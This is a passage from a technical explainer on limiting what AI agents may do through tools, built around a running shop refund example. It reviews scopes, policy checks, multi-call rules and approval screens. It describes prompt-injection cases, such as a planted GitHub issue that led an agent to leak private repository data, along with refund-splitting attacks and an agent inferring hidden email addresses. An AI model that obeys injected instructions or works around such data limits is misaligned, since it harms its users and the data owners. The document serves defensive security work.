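The shop defines the type `shop_refund` and its two special fields, `order_id` and `maximum_usd`. On the consent page, Dana can then decide whether Example Agent may refund up to 40 dollars on order 1042, which is much easier than deciding whether it may issue refunds in general. If she approves, the authorisation server attaches the details to the token, and the tool server checks each refund against them.

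The format lets the client fill in the values with or without a model. If the client copies them from a call the model proposed, a model misled by the customer's note can put 450 dollars in the request, though Dana can still catch the error on the consent page. If she instead enters the order and amount in a form that the client controls, the note can't change them.

Sharma and colleagues object that all the values must be known when the user gives permission, and that a task with many calls leads to many approvals. Neither problem affects Dana's refund, because she knows the order and amount before the agent starts. One of her colleagues with fifty refunds to process would have to approve each one separately or approve one long list. MCP's authorisation rules aren't based on RFC 9396, so the shop would also have to add support for it to the client, the authorisation server and the tool server.

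### Computing permissions from the agent's plan

MiniScope, the system designed by Zhu and colleagues, chooses among a service's existing scopes. It works as follows:

1. The agent's model writes a plan listing the tool calls it expects to make.
2. MiniScope finds the scopes that would permit each call, using the service's public documentation.
3. A solver selects the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.
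4. If the agent doesn't already have these scopes, MiniScope asks the user to allow them once, for the session or always, or to refuse them.
5. MiniScope checks every later call against the granted scopes. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and adds them only to calls that pass.

The third step is an integer linear program. Each scope v has a variable x_v, which is 1 if the user grants the scope and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) × x_v while ensuring that each planned call is covered by at least one selected scope. This step needs a solver because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

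Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five language models that received the same plans and scope lists. On synthetic requests for ten real services, the three proprietary models chose the best set of scopes 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and the two open models did so 20 to 34 per cent of the time. Most of the proprietary models' mistakes were sets that worked but granted more access than needed. The solver and the permission checks added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time.

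The model still writes the plan, so a manipulated plan can require more permissions than the task needs. In one example, a user asks the agent to answer an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope calculates that this requires full access to the mailbox, and the user can refuse to grant it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

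At the shop, a plan to call `get_order` and `issue_refund` would produce the scopes `orders:read` and `refunds:write`. These scopes exclude unrelated tools but permit any refund. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that changes the arguments of a permitted call. Permissions can also accumulate within a session, because the solver treats earlier grants as fixed when the agent makes a new plan.

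### When no grant is the smallest

MiniScope's solver returns one answer, but a task may have several equally defensible ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) formalizes this by treating tasks and grants as sets of operations, where an operation is an API method without its arguments.

A task is the set of operations it requires. A grant is one or more scopes, and its footprint is the set of operations those scopes allow. A grant is sufficient if its footprint contains the whole task, and minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. Under this definition, `refunds:write` can be a minimal sufficient grant for Dana's task, even though it permits a 450-dollar refund, because the shop offers no narrower scope.

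Two minimal grants can each allow something the other does not. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, a program can use either of these scopes:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The `bigquery` scope exposes less data than the other scope but can do more damage. MiniScope minimises the number of methods granted, so it would favour `bigquery`. A company more worried about changes than about disclosure would reasonably prefer the other scope.

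Xu checked how often this happens using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of the operations each permission allows. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook and Teams, 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of tasks had no unique smallest grant, depending on the type of authorisation, compared with 3.2 per cent of 2,822 tasks for Google. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, for example by grouping all the methods for one type of resource, so the percentages describe how the vendors divided up their permissions. Real agents might meet the problem more or less often.

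Two minimal permissions for the same task can differ greatly in how much they reach. In Microsoft Graph, a program that lists and creates OAuth permission grants can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level, 4.

Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists of sufficient grants for 285 Microsoft Graph tasks. Each list included both minimal grants and strictly larger ones. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions, so they would score almost perfectly on a test of least privilege. Xu then compared the grants on four measures of risk: the number of operations they allow, the number of those that change something, the number of services they reach and whether they include any administrative functions. In 22.1 per cent of decisions, however, another grant on the list was at least as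 good as the one chosen on all four measures and better on at least one.

These results are compatible because whether a grant is minimal depends on which operations it contains, not how many. The permission with 355 endpoints is minimal because it lacks at least one endpoint that the permission with 11 includes. In a separate test where every option was minimal, models chose the narrowest option 54.6 per cent of the time, and 79.9 per cent when told how many operations each option allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A vendor can also remove the problem by creating a permission that contains only the operations the competing grants share.

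Step-up authorisation, in which an agent requests permissions one step at a time, rarely made the final grant larger than necessary. In 23,448 synthetic Google workflows, a program that chose the narrowest option at each step ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8 per cent of the time. The main drawback of step-up authorisation is therefore how long the agent keeps each permission.

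### Matching scopes to the meaning of a task

A plan shows which tools the agent would use, but not whether the user's request calls for them. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, have the authorisation server check this. A trusted proxy records the user's request before the agent sees it and sends a copy to the server. When the agent asks for scopes, a language model at the server compares the request with each tool's name and description to judge whether the tool suits the task. The server issues a token with only the approved scopes.

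Suppose Dana asks only for the status of order 1042, and the agent requests both `orders:read` and `refunds:write`. The model should approve only `orders:read`. Without the proxy, a compromised agent could invent a request that justified a refund.

El Helou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on tasks generated from 12 real MCP servers, mixing the tools each task needed with others it did not. The results fell sharply as tasks became more complex:

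| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

These errors add up when a task needs several tools, because one refusal can stop the whole task. When the decisions for each task were counted together, the rate of wrongly withheld access reached 78 per cent on three-tool tasks. On a public dataset whose tasks mentioned their tools more explicitly, 90 per cent of decisions were correct for one-tool tasks and 82 per cent for two-tool and three-tool tasks, so accuracy was higher than in the main test only for three-tool tasks. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, which may do better. But the test picked its unsuitable tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose tools that sound relevant.

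A vague request such as "sort out order 1042" gives the model little basis for a decision. A long request can be worse if Dana pastes the customer's note into it, because the note then becomes part of the text that justifies the scopes. Even a correct match establishes only that the task calls for a refund, so the resulting token still allows refunds of other amounts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called CAPMAS that combines semantic matching with attenuation through macaroons.

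### Deriving the limit from the user's sentence

Sharma and colleagues go further with PAuth, which derives the expected arguments as well as the tool. Dana's sentence itself becomes the permission:

1. Dana signs the text of her task, and the agent sends it to the services involved.
2. Each service's own model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. The model reads the task and the tool definitions, but no web pages or customer notes.
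3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the call that the service should expect, with its arguments and any conditions. PAuth calls this a slice.
4. When the agent makes a call, the service compares it with the slice. It runs a matching call and asks the user about any other.

Some arguments depend on earlier calls, so the services sign their results. Suppose a user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase checks the signature and the condition, calculates $300, and accepts a payment of that amount to the Citi account. If the agent tries to pay $301, Chase asks the user first.

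For the instruction "Refund 40 dollars on order 1042", the shop's slice would look roughly like this:

```text
order = get_order("1042")
issue_refund(order_id = "1042", amount_usd = 40,
             reason = UNKNOWN, refund_key = order.refund_key)
```

The tool requires a reason for the refund, but Dana didn't give one, so the server would have to request it from her. If she had written "because it arrived damaged", the refund could go ahead without another question. This strict checking encourages users to write complete instructions and agents to ask for missing details before they start.

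Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, travel, shopping and office work. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interruption. The other 29 were vague or referred to information elsewhere, such as a request to update a rent payment without stating the new rent. After the researchers added the missing details, all 100 ran without interruption. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing an amount or recipient. PAuth stopped every one and had the service ask the user for permission, so an inattentive user could still let the call through.

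The perfect scores depend partly on favourable tasks. The researchers chose the clearer wording themselves, and the calls did not include attempts to deceive the user into signing a false task. If the agent rewrites Dana's instruction to fill in a detail, it could insert 450 dollars from the customer's note, and PAuth would enforce that amount once she signed. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar concern about manipulated requests, and argue that tests of least privilege should measure false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

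A mistake by the translating model is less dangerous, since it will usually produce a slice that doesn't match the correct call, so Dana will see an unnecessary question. Translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model and type of task. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service involved receives the full text of the task. If Dana asked for a refund and a parcel check in one sentence, the parcel company would learn about the refund.

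### What a narrow permission prevents

PAuth's test used calls that researchers had written. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, used calls that models proposed after reading malicious text, and compared what happened to each call under different permissions. Language models vary from run to run, so if each permission were tested separately, one might face a request to delete a file and another a harmless request to read it. Hagverdiyev instead recorded each proposed call once and replayed it under four conditions, restoring the same starting data each time:

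- **Broad token:** a valid token for the right service, with no limit on the action or resource.
- **Scoped token:** a token listing the actions and resources the task allows.
- **DPoP:** the same limits in a token tied to the client's key.
- **Open Policy Agent:** the same limits, checked by a separate policy program.

The experiment covered 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, attempted each one ten times. The table shows how often they proposed a call outside the task after reading the malicious text, and how often the service carried it out with the broad token:

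| Model | Calls outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Share of valid decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% |

Under the other three conditions, the models were deceived into making the same calls, but the services carried out none of them, so the data was unaffected. With the broad token, 405 of the 2,054 calls failed for unrelated reasons, so crediting the scopes with stopping those calls would exaggerate the benefit.

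Correct software should produce a result of zero, because Hagverdiyev had written down the permitted actions and resources for every task. The experiment shows how much a correct limit can prevent, but not whether a system could derive one from a user's request. DPoP and Open Policy Agent added no protection here because every condition except the broad token had the same limits, and the experiment involved no stolen tokens.

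The limits interfered little with legitimate work, by the measures available. None of the 2,463 permitted calls failed because of them. After a refusal, each model had one chance to continue, and the share of safe next moves ranged from 54 per cent for Mistral to 100 per cent for Qwen3. Stopping tool calls counted as a safe move, so these figures don't measure how often the models finished the user's task. On one local machine, Open Policy Agent had a median response time of 14 to 24 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds or less for the other conditions.

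Hagverdiyev checked task completion in a much smaller test, using Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. In runs with malicious text, the attack succeeded 11 times out of 24 with the broad token and never with the scoped one. The model completed its task in 5 of those runs with the broad token and 6 with the scoped one. Without an attack, it completed its task in 9 of 24 runs with either token. Scopes therefore didn't noticeably reduce completion, but the model was so weak that the test could easily have missed a difference. The model never completed the refund task, one of the six.

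The scopes in these experiments covered actions and resources, but not amounts. A token limited to refunds on order 1042 would still allow a refund of 450 dollars instead of 40. Adding the amount to the scope would prevent that, but not repeated refunds. In an earlier pilot test, Hagverdiyev saw an agent with a correctly scoped token make the same legitimate payment twice.

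## Checking each tool call before it runs

The authorisation server issues a token before the agent starts work, so the token's permissions can't depend on what the agent reads later. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the problem. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. Their demonstration account had several private repositories and a public one, where anyone could report a problem by opening an issue. One issue contained planted instructions. When the user asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues, it followed those instructions, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a publicly readable pull request (a proposed change). The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

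The GitHub server had no bug, and the token permitted every call. Nothing checked whether the agent had any reason to read private repositories when answering a question about a public one. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a scan for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories. That scan would probably have missed the salary, which doesn't look like a password or key.

Dana's token leaves a similar gap. It permits refunds in general, so the shop needs a separate decision about each one.

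### What a policy check receives

A policy check has two parts. The enforcement point holds each call until it receives a decision, and the decision point applies the rules to decide whether to allow the call. The enforcement point can be the tool server itself or a gateway in front of it. The client may also request a decision before sending a call, but the tool server can't rely on clients to do this.

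AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines the format of the question. It describes a request by its subject (who is asking), action, resource (what the action affects) and context. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose a way to build that question from an MCP call. The tool definition gains a field, `coaz`, with the value true, and its input schema gains a mapping. For `issue_refund` the mapping could be:

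```json
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject": [{ "type": "'employee'", "id": "token.sub" }],
  "resource": [{ "type": "'order'", "id": "params.arguments.order_id" }],
  "context": [{
    "agent": "token.client_id",
    "amount_usd": "params.arguments.amount_usd"
  }]
}
```

Each value is a short expression that the enforcement point evaluates. Expressions that begin with `token` read the verified access token, those that begin with `params` read the call, and text in single quotes is fixed. The mapping has no action, so the enforcement point uses the tool's name. For Dana's refund the decision point receives:

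| Part | Value | Source | Can a deceived model change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Token | No |
| Action | `issue_refund` | Name of the tool called | Yes, by calling another tool |
| Resource | Order 1042 | Argument | Yes |
| Context: agent | Example Agent | Token | No |
| Context: amount | 40 dollars | Argument | Yes |

The decision point then looks up Dana's 200-dollar limit and her earlier refunds in the shop's own records. Facts taken from a tool call's arguments are less reliable because the model supplies them. In one of Tulshibagwale and Olivier's examples, a customer lookup tool takes the current support case number from an argument. A deceived model could supply any number, so the rules would have to confirm from other records that the case exists and belongs to the employee.

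Some calls need more than one permission. A tool that copies a file, for example, needs permission to read the original and to write the copy. The enforcement point can check both permissions in one request, and the call runs only if both are granted.

If the decision point refuses the call, can't be reached or sends an invalid answer, the tool must not run, so an outage there stops every refund. The tool also must not run if the mapping fails, for instance because it refers to an argument that the call doesn't contain. The profile reports refusals as protocol errors, although MCP reserves tool execution errors for problems that the model should see and correct. A client may therefore not pass the reason to the model, which may then be unable to tell Dana why the refund failed.

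The profile is still a first draft, and its opening example omits the `context` field that its schema requires. Older software ignores the new fields. If no program on the call's path reads the mapping, the check doesn't run, and only the other controls, such as scopes, remain.

### Who writes the rules

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) divides rule-writing between the data owner and the developer of each agent. The owner sets the most that any agent may do, and the developer can only narrow that. At the shop, the finance department would set Dana's limit at 200 dollars. The agent's developer could lower it to 100 dollars for refunds made through the agent, but could not raise it to 300.

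For this to work, the platform has to identify the agent by some means outside the call's arguments. Otherwise an agent could claim to be another one and escape its own restrictions.

### Four proposed refunds

With the schema, Dana's limit and a limit for the task in place, four proposals for order 1042 have these results:

| Proposed refund | Schema: at most 500 dollars | Dana's limit: 200 dollars | Task: 40 dollars on order 1042 | Result |
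|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 dollars | Fails | Not checked | Not checked | Refused |
| 400 dollars | Passes | Fails | Not checked | Refused |
| 150 dollars | Passes | Passes | Fails | Refused, or referred to Dana |
| 40 dollars | Passes | Passes | Passes | Runs |

The tool server can reject a call for 700 dollars without the user's identity. It needs Dana's identity to reject a call for 400 dollars, and the limit for the task she requested to reject one for 150 dollars. The methods in the previous section can supply that task limit, for example as authorisation details in the token, and the mapping can then copy it into the context.

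If any program fails to pass on the limits of a permission, later checks can work correctly and still allow the wrong call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail that doesn't specify the message or recipient. The mail service validates the credential and delivers the summary to Bob.

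### Limiting tools, arguments and results

A policy can also remove tools from the model's list before the model proposes a call. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, derive a short-lived certificate from the user's request and show the model only the tools the certificate covers. If Dana asks about an order's status, the model never receives the definition of `issue_refund`. The gateway must also refuse direct calls to hidden tools, because the model might have learned their names from an earlier task or from injected text.

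Hiding dangerous tools does little when the task needs one of them. Dana's refund requires `issue_refund`, so the model can still propose a refund of 450 dollars. Zhu and Wang's certificate therefore also limits the arguments passed to a tool. If a user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50, the gateway rejects a call to create one with the amount 2350.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials in which models planned and proposed calls, and no unsafe call ran to completion. The gateway still accepted some unsafe requests as drafts for later review, at rates between 9 and 27 per cent. A stricter reading of each request removed these drafts but blocked much more legitimate work.

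A rule that checks only where a tool call sends data can miss a secret in the data. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested an agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. The agent also received planted instructions to include a secret in the upload. A rule that approved the destination let the secret through with the report. Cutting off the network stopped the leak but also blocked legitimate uploads. The agent then completed only 12 of 24 ordinary runs in the larger of two experiments.

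Singh and Srinivasa then tried checking the content of the upload. A filter that looked for whole lines from the secret file allowed all the legitimate work, but missed attacks that sent only the value from a line. Requiring an exact match with an approved text blocked the attacks, but also blocked legitimate reports that differed only in formatting. Ignoring formatting differences solved both problems, though in a test of only four runs.

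Tool results should also be limited, because anything a tool returns enters the model's input. `get_order` could omit the customer's phone number and, for a simple refund, the note that contains the injected instruction.

Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data company Redpanda, tested this approach with four models on 71 tasks, using imitations of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. Their proxy narrows queries, drops records, removes or masks fields, and blocks forbidden changes. A failure meant that protected data reached the model, that a protected value appeared word for word in the answer, or that a forbidden change went through. Both groups in this comparison received the same written rules about handling data:

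| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did permitted work without a leak or failure | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The fall from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent doesn't measure false refusals, because the policy was meant to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. The proxy left only 5 tasks unchanged, and on those, agents did what the user asked 90.0 per cent of the time. Five tasks are too few to predict how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

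In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, filtering whole records prevented failures in only 46.7 per cent of trials, because permitted records still contained sensitive fields. Removing and masking fields, guarding changes and masking credentials inside free text raised this to 100 per cent. When a second model reviewed only the agent's messages, the failure rate was still 58.6 per cent, because the data had already reached the agent.

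Hidden data can still leak by inference. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, it searched on the hidden email field and reported how many records matched, which revealed parts of the addresses. To prevent the second kind of leak, the tool would have to restrict searches on hidden fields as well as hide their values.

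### Writing rules in Progent

A policy language lets people write such rules without changing the tool's code. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed one for agents. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, the rules for Dana's task could be:

```text
forbid issue_refund when amount_usd > 200
allow  get_order    when order_id == "1042"
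allow  issue_refund when order_id == "1042" and amount_usd <= 40
```

Progent first applies the rules that forbid calls, then looks for a rule that allows the call. If it finds none, it blocks the call. A blocked call can end the task, go to the user for a decision, or return an error message to the model.

The `forbid` line would belong to a standing policy for Dana, while the `allow` lines last only for this task. Progent checks the standing policy first and uses the task's rules only if that policy neither allows nor forbids the call. The shop therefore has to write Dana's limit as a prohibition, because permission to refund up to 200 dollars would allow the 150-dollar call before Progent reached the 40-dollar rule.

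The shop should also write its own error message, because the default one tells the model to "try other tools or arguments" and continue. After a blocked refund, a model might follow that advice by splitting the amount into smaller refunds or trying `adjust_balance`. The default block would stop `adjust_balance` but not the repeated small refunds.

Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts the task's policy from the user's request and the tool definitions. The model can later propose changes based on what the tools return. An attacker could exploit this, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). To check this, a solver, which is a program that reasons about logical formulas, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no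 such call exists, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change is an expansion and needs approval. For example, if the customer's note led the model to propose raising Dana's limit to 450 dollars, the solver would find the 450-dollar call and Progent would hold the change for approval.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks on agents mentioned earlier, the current version of Progent produced these results with GPT-4o. Singh and Srinivasa give the rates of task success:

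| Measure | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 54.0% | 61.3% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. In the AgentDojo comparison, a simpler defence that only removed unneeded tools stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work. Without rules on arguments, it had to block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

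The test approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent attack success rate therefore depends on the policy-writing model mostly resisting the injected text, and owes little to the solver's guarantee. The initial policies alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of proposed changes were expansions, which suggests that such review is feasible.

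*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent on three grounds: malicious tool results could lead the model to relax a policy, the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and attacks on the agent's written answers are outside its control. Requiring approval before a policy is expanded addresses the first criticism, but the other two still apply. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs.

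### Rules over several calls

In the GitHub demonstration, reading an issue, reading a private repository and opening a pull request could each be legitimate, but doing all three caused harm. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An agent at the shop has all three if it can read customers' addresses, read a stranger's note and send a message to the parcel company.

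A check can't detect the combination by looking at each call alone, so it needs a record of earlier calls. For GitHub, Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. Under that rule, the agent could still have read the malicious issue, but the gateway would have blocked its next call to a private repository.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes a more general method. The gateway assigns every tool to a type of action, such as "read" or "send externally", and keeps a history that the model can't edit. The policy lists pairs of types that must not occur in one session, and the gateway refuses any call that would complete a forbidden pair. For example, a policy can prevent an agent that has read confidential data from sending an external message.

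An attacker might avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying the data to a new file and sending that file to a colleague. The policy can also forbid longer sequences, such as a read followed by a write and then an internal send.

Muruaga proves that the pair rule prevents every forbidden outcome if each one requires at least one pair on the list. When the agent proposes the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses the second. The proof assumes that the list is complete and doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway decides on one call at a time. If two calls arrived together, each could pass before the history included the other.

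In one test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether a model resisted the attack. With the full system, which also checks whether an action fits the declared task, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Type of attack | No defence | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
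| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Making unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway considerably reduced the share of tasks completed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. In a comparison using hand-written policies and an earlier version of Progent, Progent and Muruaga's system both stopped every attack and completed similar shares of tasks. Progent completed 88.5 per cent of office tasks and Muruaga's system 86.7 per cent.

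The system depends heavily on a complete list. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 544 cases of data theft, the full list stopped every case, but removing one pair let 39.9 per cent through. Even the full list stopped only about 40 per cent of attacks that did harm directly. Many of these attacks needed just one permitted action, as a 450-dollar refund does, so the shop also needs limits on tool arguments.

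Forbidding pairs can also block useful work. Dana may want the agent to look up an order and email the customer, which involves reading private data and sending it out. Muruaga lets a declared task exempt a pair before the session starts, but this removes the protection when it may be needed. The shop could instead permit only messages to the address on the order, which again requires a rule about the call's arguments.

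An attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another gets past the system. The shop also has to decide what counts as a session, since MCP no longer has its own. The shop could include an identifier for each task in the token, so the gateway can group calls by task.

A list of an agent's actions doesn't show why the agent took them. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that a decision may require: who passed authority to whom, and where the information behind the call came from. A 40-dollar refund would have Dana's authority whether Dana requested it or a customer's note suggested it, so only the record of where the request came from distinguishes the two cases.

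### Shared limits and unfinished calls

Enforcing a limit on a total also requires a record of earlier calls. Suppose Dana may refund 200 dollars a day, and two agents working for her each propose a 150-dollar refund at the same moment. If both checks read the day's total before either refund is complete, both pass and the shop pays 300 dollars. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. The check would then reserve 150 dollars for one agent and refuse the other.

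If the connection fails before the payment service replies, the shop should keep the money reserved until it finds out whether the refund went through. Withdrawing Dana's permission at that point would block a second attempt, but it wouldn't show whether the first had succeeded.

### Resources an agent acquires during a task

All the calls so far use authority that existed when the task began, but some tools create new authority. Suppose the agent opens a shipping account with the parcel company to send a replacement, and the company returns a key that can also read every address the shop has used. The policy check covered the request to open an account, but not whether the agent may use everything the key permits.

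*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* gives three examples in which ordinary checks miss such a problem:

- An agent may spend 20 dollars on a computer with read-only access. The price and payment are correct, but the provider supplies an administrator's credential.
- An agent may have one helper. It uses four account names to enrol four free helpers, so a spending limit never applies.
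- An agent buys a service and receives a refund, but the credential that came with the service still works.

The paper's remedy is to treat the use of a new resource as a separate decision. A broker, which is a program outside the agent, first quarantines whatever the provider returns. It then uses the provider's own records, rather than the agent's order, to establish what the resource can do. If those powers, combined with everything the agent already holds, fit the task's limits, the broker activates the resource. The agent receives only a handle, and the broker checks every later use. If the provider's records are missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.

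At the shop, the broker could ask the parcel company for a key with fewer permissions, or keep the key itself and allow only the replacement shipment. This requires a provider that reports what a resource can actually do and a way to keep the credential from the agent.

The paper's reference model accepted all 20 legitimate test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller test that started software containers, both legitimate cases succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the design follows its rules, but not that those rules cover what real providers might return.

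### Wrong rules and false refusals

A policy check applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. If the finance department mistakenly entered Dana's limit as 2,000 dollars, the decision point would approve her 400-dollar refund. Automatic analysis can find rules that conflict or never apply, but Millstone and colleagues point out that it can't find a valid rule that differs from what the organisation intended.

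Translating a written policy into rules introduces further mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded 44.1 to 46.5 per cent of the time without the checks, depending on the model, and with the checks, no attack that the benchmark counted ran. But on the travel tasks, the checks allowed an attacker's calendar event because a rule was weaker than the written clause it came from. One model also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The written policy didn't forbid that, so a perfect translation would have allowed it too.

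The benchmark's score also missed some harm from injected instructions. They led to deletions in nine office tests and diverted payments to payees already on the user's list. A rule that permits known payees doesn't establish that the user meant to pay a particular payee.

*Sapien* (2026) uses a stricter test for such gaps. It assumes an attacker already controls the agent. A second agent receives the policy and the attacker's goal, and the policy fails if this agent finds any permitted series of calls that achieves the goal. The shop could use this method to check whether Dana's rules allow someone to pay out 450 dollars, for example through several small refunds.

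Overly strict rules and wrong descriptions of what a tool does both cause false refusals. If the policy wrongly lists `get_order` as sending data outside the company, the check may block harmless lookups. If the policy omits an outside transfer that the tool does make, the check may allow a leak. This is one reason to treat a tool's annotations as only one input to a decision, and to review the policy when the tool's code changes.

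Filtering can also mislead the model. Suppose `get_order` hides an earlier refund from Dana because another department made it. The model may tell her that the customer has received no refund, and she may approve a second one. A notice that some records are missing would help her, although Millstone and colleagues observe that it can reveal that protected data exists.

### Information that may guide a call

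Some tasks require information from outside sources. Suppose Dana writes, "Refund the repair cost the customer gives in the note." The agent must then get the correct amount from text that might also contain an attack. *ActGov* (2026) identifies this as a particular difficulty for policies, because the agent must take the target of an action from outside material while ignoring malicious instructions there.

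*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes information that helps an agent choose among permitted actions from information that would expand what it is permitted to do. For example, if the user has named a colleague as a recipient, the agent can get the colleague's address from a staff directory. But an instruction in a document to copy in someone else doesn't permit the agent to add that person, however relevant the document is to the task.

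Dana could apply this by letting the agent take the repair cost from the note, but only for order 1042 and only up to 50 dollars. The check would accept a cost of 35 dollars without verifying that the customer reported it honestly. It would refuse a cost of 450 dollars or refer the request to Dana.

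## Asking a person to approve an action

Some refunds pass every automatic rule but still need Dana's approval, for example when the model took the amount from the customer's note. Dana consented to Example Agent's connection when she set it up, but that consent covers refunds in general and may be months old. Approving a particular refund is a separate decision, which she makes just before the money moves.

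| | Consent to a connection | Approval of an action |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May Example Agent issue refunds for Dana? | Should it return 40 dollars on order 1042? |
| When Dana answers | Once, when she connects the agent | Each time the shop refers a call to her |
| What the screen must show | The program, the service, the permissions, how long they last and where the authorisation code will go | The operation, the order, the amount, who receives the money and whether anyone can undo it |
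| What her answer produces | An access token for many calls | Permission for one call |

A step-up request also interrupts a task, but it asks Dana to consent to a wider permission, not to approve a refund.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that besides whether an agent has permission, they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

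### What the approval screen has to show

For the 40-dollar refund, the shop could display this:

```text
Return 40.00 US dollars to the customer?

Your request:      "Refund 40 dollars on order 1042"
Order:             1042, paid 120.00, refunded so far 0.00
Money goes to:     the card that paid for the order
Reason:            damaged (chosen by the agent)
Requested through: Example Agent

Nobody can reverse this refund.
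Your approval covers one refund and expires in 5 minutes.

[Return 40.00 dollars]     [Do not refund]
```

Dana's own words appear near the amount so that she can compare the two. If the model had proposed 150 dollars, she would see the difference without remembering what she typed. The screen also labels the reason as the agent's choice, because she never gave one.

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the pending call, the shop's records and a saved copy of Dana's message. If the model wrote the summary, injected text could lead it to describe a 150-dollar refund as a 40-dollar one.

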